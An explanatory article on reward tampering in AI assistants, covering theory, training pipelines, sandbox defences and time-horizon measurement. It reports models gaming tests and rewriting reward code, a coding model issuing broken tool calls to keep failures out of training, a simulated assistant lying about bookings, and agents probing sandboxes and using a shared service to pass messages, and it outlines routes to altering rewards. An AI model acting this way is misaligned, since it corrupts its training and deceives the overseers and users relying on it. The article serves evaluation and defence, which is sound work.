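# How close today's AI assistants are to being able to tamper with their own reward

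## What reward tampering is and what a system would need to do it

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an AI system changes the process that produces its training reward, instead of doing the task that the reward should encourage. The reward is a number that a program or a person assigns to something the system has done, and a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the system. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an article from Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, compares reward tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary. But a reward also shapes what the system does next, so a system that sets its own reward takes over part of its own training.

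The worry about reward tampering is older than today's assistants. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat. Writers on AI later borrowed the word "wireheading" for machines that do something similar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. For an assistant built on a language model, software usually does the job of that sensor, and assistants now write and run a great deal of software.

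### How developers train an assistant

An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Training has several stages, each with its own training signal, meaning everything that determines how the weights change.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that came next more probable. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, describes this as learning a function from examples, with the text so far as the input and the next word as the label. Nobody scores the network on a task at this stage.

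Next, people rate the model's answers. People read slowly, so developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings. This second model scores far more answers than any team could, and its scores serve as rewards.

Reinforcement learning with automatic graders is the training stage that matters most for tampering. A grader is any program, model or person that scores a model's output. The developer sets a task with a checkable result, such as repairing software, and the model works on it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that it is not supposed to leave. Each attempt is called an episode. When it ends, the grader inspects the result and assigns a reward to the model's behaviour.

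Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used one of the simplest algorithms for this, REINFORCE, and its update rule makes clear where tampering would act:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the task, y is the model's response, and π is the probability that the model gives to that response. The reward is r, the baseline b is a running average of recent rewards, and η sets the step size. The update makes the response more probable if r is above b and less probable if r is below it. The quality of the response affects the update only through r, so anything that sets r also decides what the model learns. Developers use more elaborate algorithms for their large models, but those algorithms use the reward in much the same way.

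The weights change only during these updates. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at particular points in training and eventually releases one. Its weights stay fixed while customers use it, and a conversation changes only the text the model has to work with. News reports are sometimes unclear about this. DailyAI reported in *AI models can cheat, lie, and game the system for rewards* (2024) that ChatGPT learns from a click on the thumbs-up button. Cohen explains more accurately in the interview that users cannot enter rewards on the fly and that developers supply them in the training data. A click can affect a model only if the developer collects it and trains on it later.

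### Hacking, tampering and the edited test file

Suppose a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) has to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. One program runs twenty tests on the function, and another turns the share of passed tests into a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent can solve the task, or it can write code that passes those twenty tests and does nothing else. The crudest way is to print the expected outputs, which *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a compilation from Anthropic's model documentation, gives as its plainest example. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes a command that ends the program with the exit code for success before any test can fail. Both are reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader while the scoring process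 runs as its developers wrote it.

An agent commits reward tampering if it finds the program that computes its reward and rewrites it to return 1 every time. If it makes the same edit in a test whose score is not used for training, it commits evaluation tampering instead. The developers then have a false test result, but the edit has not changed the model's weights.

Not all writers separate reward tampering from reward hacking in this way. Anthropic treats tampering as an especially troubling form of "specification gaming", and Africa and Ting count wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. But Africa and Ting also give the best reason for separating the two, which is that they need different remedies. Hacking calls for better tasks and tests. Better tests don't help against an agent that can rewrite the scoring program, so the developer needs a system in which the agent cannot gain control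 of its reward.

Editing the test file is harder to classify. The agent leaves the scoring program alone but deletes the tests that its code fails, so the program correctly reports that everything passed. The classification depends on a distinction that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the reward process into a reward function, which turns information into a number, and the inputs that give the function information about the world. An agent tampers with the function when it improperly changes the function's code, its output or the human feedback that trains it. It tampers with the inputs when it changes how they relate to the facts of the task, beyond what the designers intended. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online guide, describes input tampering as giving the reward function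 the same inputs that a good outcome would have produced.

The scoring program takes as input the test results that the test file produces. If an agent weakens that file, a passing result no longer shows that the code works. The agent has tampered with the inputs, which is reward tampering if training uses the score. If the grader runs its own clean copy of the tests, the edit has no effect and counts as a failed attempt. If the task was to update the tests, an honest edit stays within the intended range.

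The early exit is harder to classify, because it also breaks the link between good code and a good result. It counts as hacking because the agent alters only the work it submits, whereas an agent that edits the test file alters part of the system that judges the work.

### When tampering pays

Everitt and colleagues formalised the problem using a small simulated world in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its observed reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function at that time. The reward its designers intend is R(S_t; Θ_*), where Θ_* is the correct reward function. The agent can therefore raise its observed reward by improving the state, as the designers want, or by changing Θ_t. Two floor tiles hold the values of a rock and a diamond, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on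 its tile. The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In a second version, the agent can stick fake diamonds over its own camera lens, so it covers its view with them and walks to the goal area.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a companion post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes training two agents in a similar world. The standard agent quickly found the tampering strategy. It collected more reward than the other agent but did much worse on diamonds, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would have picked the wrong agent.

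Their test for whether an agent has a motive to tamper requires that the agent can tamper and that tampering would increase its observed reward. Their causal diagrams can rule out a motive but cannot prove that one exists, so they claimed only that a standard agent may have one. They modelled agents that keep learning while deployed, and left to later work the details of training in separate phases, which is how developers train assistants. They did not expect barriers around the reward process to hold indefinitely against more capable agents. They preferred designs that remove the motive, such as an agent that judges every future plan by its current reward function and so gains nothing by changing its future one.

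Africa and Ting worked out how strong the incentive to manipulate reward can be. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, manipulation is always available and always yields 1, and honest work yields an average of at most r_task, which is below 1. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, constant manipulation is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is always positive and grows as the task gets harder.

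They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using the grade each model gave itself as its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy sat near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. The experiment leaves out most of what makes tampering difficult, since the researchers gave the models control of the reward and there was no code to find or alter. But it does show that the update rule alone can teach a model to inflate its reward, with no sign that the model planned anything.

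### The argument that advanced agents would do it

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the stronger argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would set out to control its own reward, because it cannot learn from its observations that the reward stands for something else.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses equally well, that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which gives the agent reason to control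 what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind each step. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the value of gaining information. It must not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and it must lose little by experimenting. The remaining assumptions concern whether an agent could then permanently secure its reward against human resistance. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is so much simpler than any theory about a computer on Earth running a chess game that the program would never test the second.

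Unlike the chess program, a coding assistant already needs detailed knowledge of computers, test suites and scoring scripts to do its work, so it needs little extra knowledge to form the hypothesis that a script sets the reward. Cohen makes this point about any agent whose tasks require it to understand the machinery around it.

The main objection is that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that aims at reward. Reward adjusts weights, and the resulting system may be disposed to win at chess or to write working code. Cohen replies in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, with the case of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and has fifty tries at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game, and Cohen expects the agent to use the same strategy in other settings. This makes it likely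 that a very capable agent can reason about the source of its reward. But only observation of actual models can show whether an agent acts on that reasoning when doing the task is no longer the way to get the most reward.

### Six conditions and four settings

The two-part test of Everitt and colleagues covers opportunity and payoff, and the dispute over Cohen's argument brings in knowledge and motive. For an assistant whose weights change only in training, the requirements come to six:

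1. There is a live training signal, so that some process is turning behaviour into changes in weights, either the model's own or those of a successor, a later model that it helps to train.
2. There is a way to change that signal, which means write access, by permission or in practice, to a file, record or setting on which the reward depends.
3. The model has knowledge of both the signal and the way to change it.
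4. The model has the ability to carry the change through, sometimes over many steps without help, which is why evaluators measure time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete.
5. The model has the inclination to make the change when it could do the task instead.
6. The change lasts long enough to affect training before a person or an automatic check reverses it.

Knowledge is the least strict requirement. The self-grading experiment suggests that training can reinforce a trick that a model found by accident. But the longer and more unusual the route to the reward, the less likely a model is to find it this way.

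Any claim about whether a model can tamper with its reward has to specify a setting, because the same weights can run under different conditions. When customers use the assistant, its weights are fixed and there is normally no reward to tamper with. During reinforcement learning, every episode has a reward signal, though the sandbox should keep the model away from the code that computes it. In an evaluation, researchers score the model but don't train it on the score. Misconduct in that setting is evaluation tampering, which is evidence about a model's ability and inclination to tamper with its reward but is not itself reward tampering.

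In the least familiar setting, the developer's engineers use a model to work on the company's own software, which can include the code that trains the next model. The assistant's own weights stay fixed during this work, but its write access may let it change a successor's reward.

### The judgement of 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which a model occasionally rewrote its own reward function. DailyAI quoted them as writing that current frontier models, the most capable at the time, "almost certainly do not pose a risk of reward tampering". How close today's assistants are to tampering depends largely on whether the researchers' reasons for saying so still hold.

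The clearest reason was Anthropic's judgment that models in everyday use, such as Claude 3, probably had little situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what they are and whether they are in training. The researchers had to tell their experimental models about the training. Another reason was that the researchers had to give these models access to a version of their own code. The last was that the models tampered in far fewer than one in a hundred trials, even after training that deliberately rewarded dishonesty, and a model without that training never tried.

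The models made the edit, so inability to make it was not one of the grounds for confidence. The experiment did not show whether a model could get past real defences by a longer route, or whether a change to a real training run would survive. Anthropic's article was more cautious than the quoted sentence and made no claim about how inclined frontier models were to tamper in realistic situations. The confidence of 2024 therefore rested more on models' low awareness and lack of opportunity than on any measurement of what they would do with more awareness and an opportunity to tamper.

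The 2024 researchers expected those grounds to weaken. They wrote that situational awareness would probably rise, and that the risk would grow with more capable models and more complex training. Models' lack of inclination to tamper already looks less certain. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew were hackable, and in simulations it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. This experimental model doesn't establish how released assistants behave, but its environments came from Anthropic's production training, whereas the 2024 team had to build a special curriculum of dishonest tasks. Knowledge, access and inclination all need checking again on current models. The 2024 experiment also left open how long a route to tampering a model can complete and whether its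 change would last, so these need checking too.

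## Finding what trains the assistant and who can change it

Two of the six conditions, a live training signal and a way to change it, depend more on the developer's systems than on the model, so an evaluator can check them before testing the model's behaviour. To do this, the evaluator follows one conversation through those systems until it either changes some model's weights or goes no further, and identifies which people, programs and models can alter what passes through at each step.

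### From a conversation to a weight update

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trains its Composer model partly on customers' sessions, so its systems contain every step from a user's response to a change in the model's weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work, and data pipelines carry the records to the training system, which turns them into rewards and adjusts the weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new checkpoint and gives it to customers if nothing has become significantly worse.

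An evaluator can divide a route like this into six links:

1. A program records what the model did and how the user reacted. Cursor's recording starts in the user's editor. If the agent can run commands on the same computer, the evaluator needs to know whether those commands can alter the record.
2. A filter selects the records that go into training. The filter belongs to the training signal as much as the reward does, because a discarded record has no effect on the weights.
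3. A grader turns each record into a reward. It may be a formula, a test suite, a person or another model.
4. The rewards sit in storage until the training program reads them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, when it trains on simulated tasks, saves attempts to a network file system together with their "advantages", which measure how each attempt's reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task. An agent that could write to that file system could change its training without going near the grader.
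5. The training program computes new weights and passes them on. Cursor uploads the changes to shared storage, and the servers that run the model during training, which a partner company helps to operate, download them from there.
6. Somebody, or some automatic rule, decides whether the new checkpoint goes into use.

At each link, the evaluator looks for the account that runs the program, then checks whether any command the model can issue would act with that account's permissions. If the developer never uses a conversation for training, the trace ends at the first link.

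Memory is often confused with training. Even with fixed weights, an assistant may behave differently from one day to the next because its context, the text it receives before it answers, has changed. Many assistants save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, and coding agents often keep a file of instructions in the project folder. An agent that writes "always report that the tests passed" into such a file has changed its own future behaviour, but it has not changed any reward.

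When an assistant starts behaving differently, an evaluator can check whether the change came from memory or training by repeating the request from a fresh account with no saved notes or files. If the new behaviour disappears, it came from the context. If it persists, the developer may have released a new checkpoint, or may only have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Memory can still affect the weights indirectly, when saved notes shape an answer, the user rates that answer and the developer trains on the rating.

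### Access in the four settings

The same trace gives different results in each of the four settings.

| Setting | Is a training signal live? | Can the model change it? | Whose weights would change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use | Usually not, unless the developer trains on ratings or logs | Through its effect on users; normally not through write access | Those of a later version |
| Reinforcement-learning training | Yes, in every episode | Only if the isolation fails, or if the model grades itself | Its own |
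| Evaluation | No, unless the developer reuses the results for training | It may be able to change the test score | Normally nobody's |
| Internal use by staff | Yes, if the work touches a model in training | As far as its write access extends | Those of a successor |

Training and evaluation are more alike than they appear in the table. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its agents. An evaluation there goes through much the same steps as a training episode, except that its results are used to measure the model, not to update it. A model may therefore face almost identical surroundings in both, and an evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to check how the scores are used.

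Test scores can also affect training without entering a reward. In its five-hour cycle, Cursor uses them to help decide whether a checkpoint reaches customers, whose reactions supply the next round of training data. An agent that falsified those scores could keep a checkpoint in the cycle that Cursor would otherwise have rejected. If later training starts from that checkpoint, it depends on the test score, even if the test is called an "evaluation".

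### How customer use reaches training

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings helped change ChatGPT in ways the company did not want. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains updates with a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An update to the GPT-4o model, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

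OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Results from automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

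The repair shows the difference between context and weights. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which replaced the weights and took about a day.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account cannot show how much the clicks contributed. There is also no sign that the model was trying to get clicks. But the case does show that customers' clicks in a mass-market product can help set the reward for a later version.

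Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the answers these users had liked and disliked, then used the new version in the next round.

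In one scenario, a user tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the failure, and within a few rounds it was telling them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about harmful habits, and only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise this group from details in their profiles and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

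The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, with little effect. They also had a second model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the lies, but the model being trained began to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was worse at catching. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed almost no change.

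These were small models from 2024 with simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledged that some scenarios were unrealistic, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would do such things. They are more useful as a warning that normal average ratings and benchmark scores don't rule out harm from training on ratings, because the harm may fall on a few users whom the benchmarks do not represent. Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

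### Products that train on live use

For Cursor, live use is a routine source of reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

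$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever it estimates that the chance of a suggestion being accepted is below 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called the approach unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid raters, and released a new model every few months.

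Users often want Tab to suggest nothing. Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks, found less welcome ways to avoid a negative reward. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the problem and changed the reward.

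The other case involved the filter on training data. Cursor discarded any record in which its model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. Composer began to issue broken tool calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. An evaluator who examined only the reward formula would have missed the problem, because the weakness was in the rule for which records to keep.

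### When influence over ratings becomes tampering

Composer's broken tool calls were hacking rather than tampering, even though they changed what went into its own training data. The filter ran as Cursor had written it, and the model altered only its own output. Most attempts to win good ratings are hacking for the same reason. When the simulated assistant lied to its user about a booking, the user still chose the rating and the system recorded it correctly.

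A model tampers with its reward when it changes the rating process itself. An agent that controls a web browser might click the thumbs-up button on its own answer. An agent with access to the ratings database might change stored thumbs-down records to thumbs-up, or delete them. In both cases, the feedback used in training no longer comes from the person who was supposed to give it.

The boundary is less clear with human raters than with test files, because a user is both the person the assistant serves and the grader. Williams and colleagues connect their results with earlier theoretical work on "feedback tampering", where a system influences the people who judge it. A single misleading answer is best treated as part of the work that the user judges. A model that spent weeks making a user dependent on it, or that threatened to delete the user's files after a bad rating, would be acting on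 the judge. No precise point separates the two, so for cases in between, an evaluator should describe what happened rather than rely on the label.

### Where the reward code runs

Reinforcement-learning setups usually protect the reward code by running it on a different machine from the agent. DeepSeek runs its training programs on trusted servers and its agents' sandboxes elsewhere, and the network allows the two to communicate only through a single service. An agent in such a sandbox cannot simply edit the reward program to return 1.

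But the reward program needs information about what happened, much of which comes from the sandbox. Huang and colleagues list exit codes, printed output and the share of tests passed among the signals the system scores. In the terms Everitt and colleagues introduced, the separate machine protects the reward function but leaves its inputs exposed. An evaluator therefore needs to know where each input came from and whether the agent could have written it.

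One way developers can protect the inputs is to keep the tests away from the agent until it has finished. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a system that copies the checking program into the sandbox after the agent exits, runs it and deletes it. The paper presents this as closing the main route to reward hacking on such tasks. The agent cannot read or edit the checker before it is copied in, but it may have altered the machine on which the checker will run.

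*Avalon-M1* (2026) guards against that possibility by treating everything inside the sandbox as untrustworthy. A check that runs there relies on ordinary tools, such as the program that lists files, and an agent could replace those tools with versions that hide its changes. Checking the tools' digital fingerprints does not help if the tool that computes them is in the same sandbox. A server outside the sandbox therefore fetches a list of the important files with the times of their last changes and compares it with a list from before the agent started. Grading everything on that server would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but the server would then run the agent's code next to the reference answers, on a machine that every session shares.

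*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes computing the reward from a record that the agent cannot write. Every command passes through a program that signs a description of it, and the signing key is on a different network from the agent. When the episode ends, a separate program with no network connection checks the signatures and calculates the reward. If the record fails the check, the reward is 0.

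Ghosh tested Claude models on a job that involved replacing a leaked password-like key without opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 episodes, the agents opened a forbidden file because they searched the whole code repository for the leaked key. When the instructions repeated the rule at that step, this happened in none of 24 episodes. A grader that checked only the final result would not have detected the violations. Signatures guarantee that the record is genuine, but the scoring rules can still be wrong. Ghosh therefore also requires every grader, before anyone uses it, to give full marks to honest solutions and zero to a set of scripted cheats, though this covers only cheats that somebody has thought of.

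The origin of the tasks also matters, because an agent that prepares them has write access to part of a training signal, even if nobody has ever given it permission to edit reward code. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the environments in which other agents later train. The builders use separate accounts, and the platform removes leftover data so that the tasks don't include their answers. Cursor has agents delete features from working software. The training task is then to write the feature again, with the existing tests as the reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, which was reward hacking rather than tampering.

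### When the grader is a model

Access control offers little protection when the model supplies its own grade. Africa and Ting designed an experiment to measure the effect of letting a model's grade of its own work set its reward. In the control condition, the model answered a question and an outside measure set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the grade setting the reward and not from the act of grading.

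Africa and Ting ran this on three tasks: labeling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples. They measured grade inflation as the average grade a model gave itself minus its average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the self-grade set the reward; when it did not, models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low. Mistral-7B still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its grader at the same time.

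Part of the 0.55 for summaries may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text and so gives a low score to a good summary in different words. The honest condition also did not reward accurate grades, so the model had no pressure to correct its overconfidence. The difference of about 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence than either number alone. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist the temptation to inflate their grades or might inflate them more subtly. They add that a model more aware of its situation might inflate its grades even when they do not set its reward, for instance to influence whether the developer releases it.

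Researchers continue to develop training methods in which a model grades itself. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses a copy of the model to judge its reasoning about sound, and adds that judgment to a reward for correct final answers. *RecurSE* (2026) uses no outside reward. Its model judges answers against a list of criteria, a copy with the same current weights scores the reasoning behind those judgments, and the scores are used to update the model. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write its own criteria, and acknowledges that the model could write a few trivial ones and satisfy them. An additional reward based on independent criteria provides some protection against this.

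An evaluator should also find out when the grader changes. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a fixed judge, which is a frozen copy of the model, with a moving judge, which uses the weights currently in training. Every update to the model also updates the moving judge, so the model's current behaviour affects how it will be graded later. This is not tampering, because the designers intend it. Since such a model can change its training signal by design, it is useful to ask how much of the reward comes from a source that the model does not influence.

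### Permissions on paper and in practice

A diagram of who may write to what shows only the intended permissions, and checking nothing else is a common mistake. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a better approach. Its sandboxes are supposed to have no direct internet access. The network itself has to enforce this, because the model can see and remove settings that merely direct traffic through an approved server. Each sandbox also tests the restriction at startup by trying to contact three internal addresses that should be unreachable. If any of them responds, the attempt fails at once. Three addresses are a small sample, but the test would catch a misconfigured sandbox.

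Agents also test these boundaries. In DeepSeek's sandboxes, they searched the platform's own files and communication channels for leftover answers. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, an agent opened a connection from its cloud machine to an outside address without being instructed to.

Delegated permissions are easy to miss on a diagram. DeepSeek's platform lets authorised agents create sub-projects and pass on permissions within them, up to the limit of what the parent project holds. An evaluator who checks only an agent's own account may therefore find few permissions, even though the agent can get more through a project it is allowed to create. The evaluator needs to establish the most permissions the agent could acquire.

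An evaluator may also overlook services that several agents share, such as a package store or a log server that every sandbox can write to, even after confirming that each sandbox is closed to the internet and to the reward code. Cursor's training environments run on the same computing platform as its customers' cloud agents, with a separate virtual machine for each. At OpenAI, training and evaluation runs used one container system, and many of them shared a single credential for the internal package service. OpenAI reported after its July 2026 incident that agents had turned this service into a message board. A shared service can carry information or files from a test into a training run, so the evaluator needs to trace what each agent can write and who reads it.

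### What developers leave unpublished

Outsiders can complete only part of this trace. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update names the kinds of reward used but not their weights. The Tab post explains its reward with a simplified example, and the real reward is more complicated. Published descriptions of training systems tend to cover their architecture, but an evaluator would also need a list of the accounts that can change reward code, stored rewards and filters, and logs of who has changed them.

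Records of what happens during training are even scarcer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had two staff members and a contractor at OpenAI for six days after the July incident. They focused on one week of that month and mostly left aside the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for the ability to search training data with automatic classifiers, which would let investigators count how often similar behaviour occurred there.

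Developers can choose to give outside evaluators deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such access helps an evaluator measure a model's abilities and inclinations, but does not by itself show which accounts can write to the next model's reward. Until a developer shares its records of those permissions, an outside evaluator should list write access as unknown rather than absent.

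## Measuring how long a system can work without help

Permissions determine which ways of reaching a reward are open to a model, but the model must also be able to complete all the steps. When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, it observed that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single action. A time horizon measures this ability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

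A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours. People often misread it as the length of time the model works. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method ignores how long the model takes.

### How METR derives a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about 8 hours. A program scores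 every task, and the researchers checked that at least one person could complete each.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. They know the field but not the particular project. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean.
2. The model attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and no help, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
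3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Groups of similar tasks count for less, so that ten versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) writes it with the horizon as one of its parameters, which with natural logarithms gives

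$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h_{50} - \ln t)$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h₅₀/t) raised to the power β. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the odds by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

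### What a 12-hour horizon implies

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. Take 70 minutes as the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 12 hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10.3} \approx 0.595$$

The model's 50% horizon is 12 hours. On a four-hour task, which is a third as long, its odds of success are 3 to the power 0.595, or about 1.92 to 1. This is a 66% chance, so the model would still fail about a third of the time.

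Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For this model the horizon comes to 18 minutes at 90%, 5 minutes at 95% and only 19 seconds at 99%.

The last figure is not very reliable, because small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. With that ratio, the 99% horizon of a 12-hour model would be about three and a half minutes, eleven times the last figure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* also discusses an exponential decay curve, in which every extra minute of work carries the same risk of failure. Under that curve, the 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes and the 80% horizon nearly four hours. The 80% horizon is too long for the curve to describe the model in the example, although both curves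 give the same 50% horizon.

The tasks are also poorly suited to measuring 99% reliability. Those that take people less than a minute are single-step questions that, according to Kwa and colleagues, require no agency, so they show little about whether a model can carry out even a short plan. A few faulty tasks can also spoil the measurement, since even a perfect model would score only 98% if the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on two tasks in a hundred. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision of the suite, METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because they had confusing descriptions or scoring errors or were easy to reward-hack.

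### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. On the revised suite of 228 tasks, METR estimated about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long.

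METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

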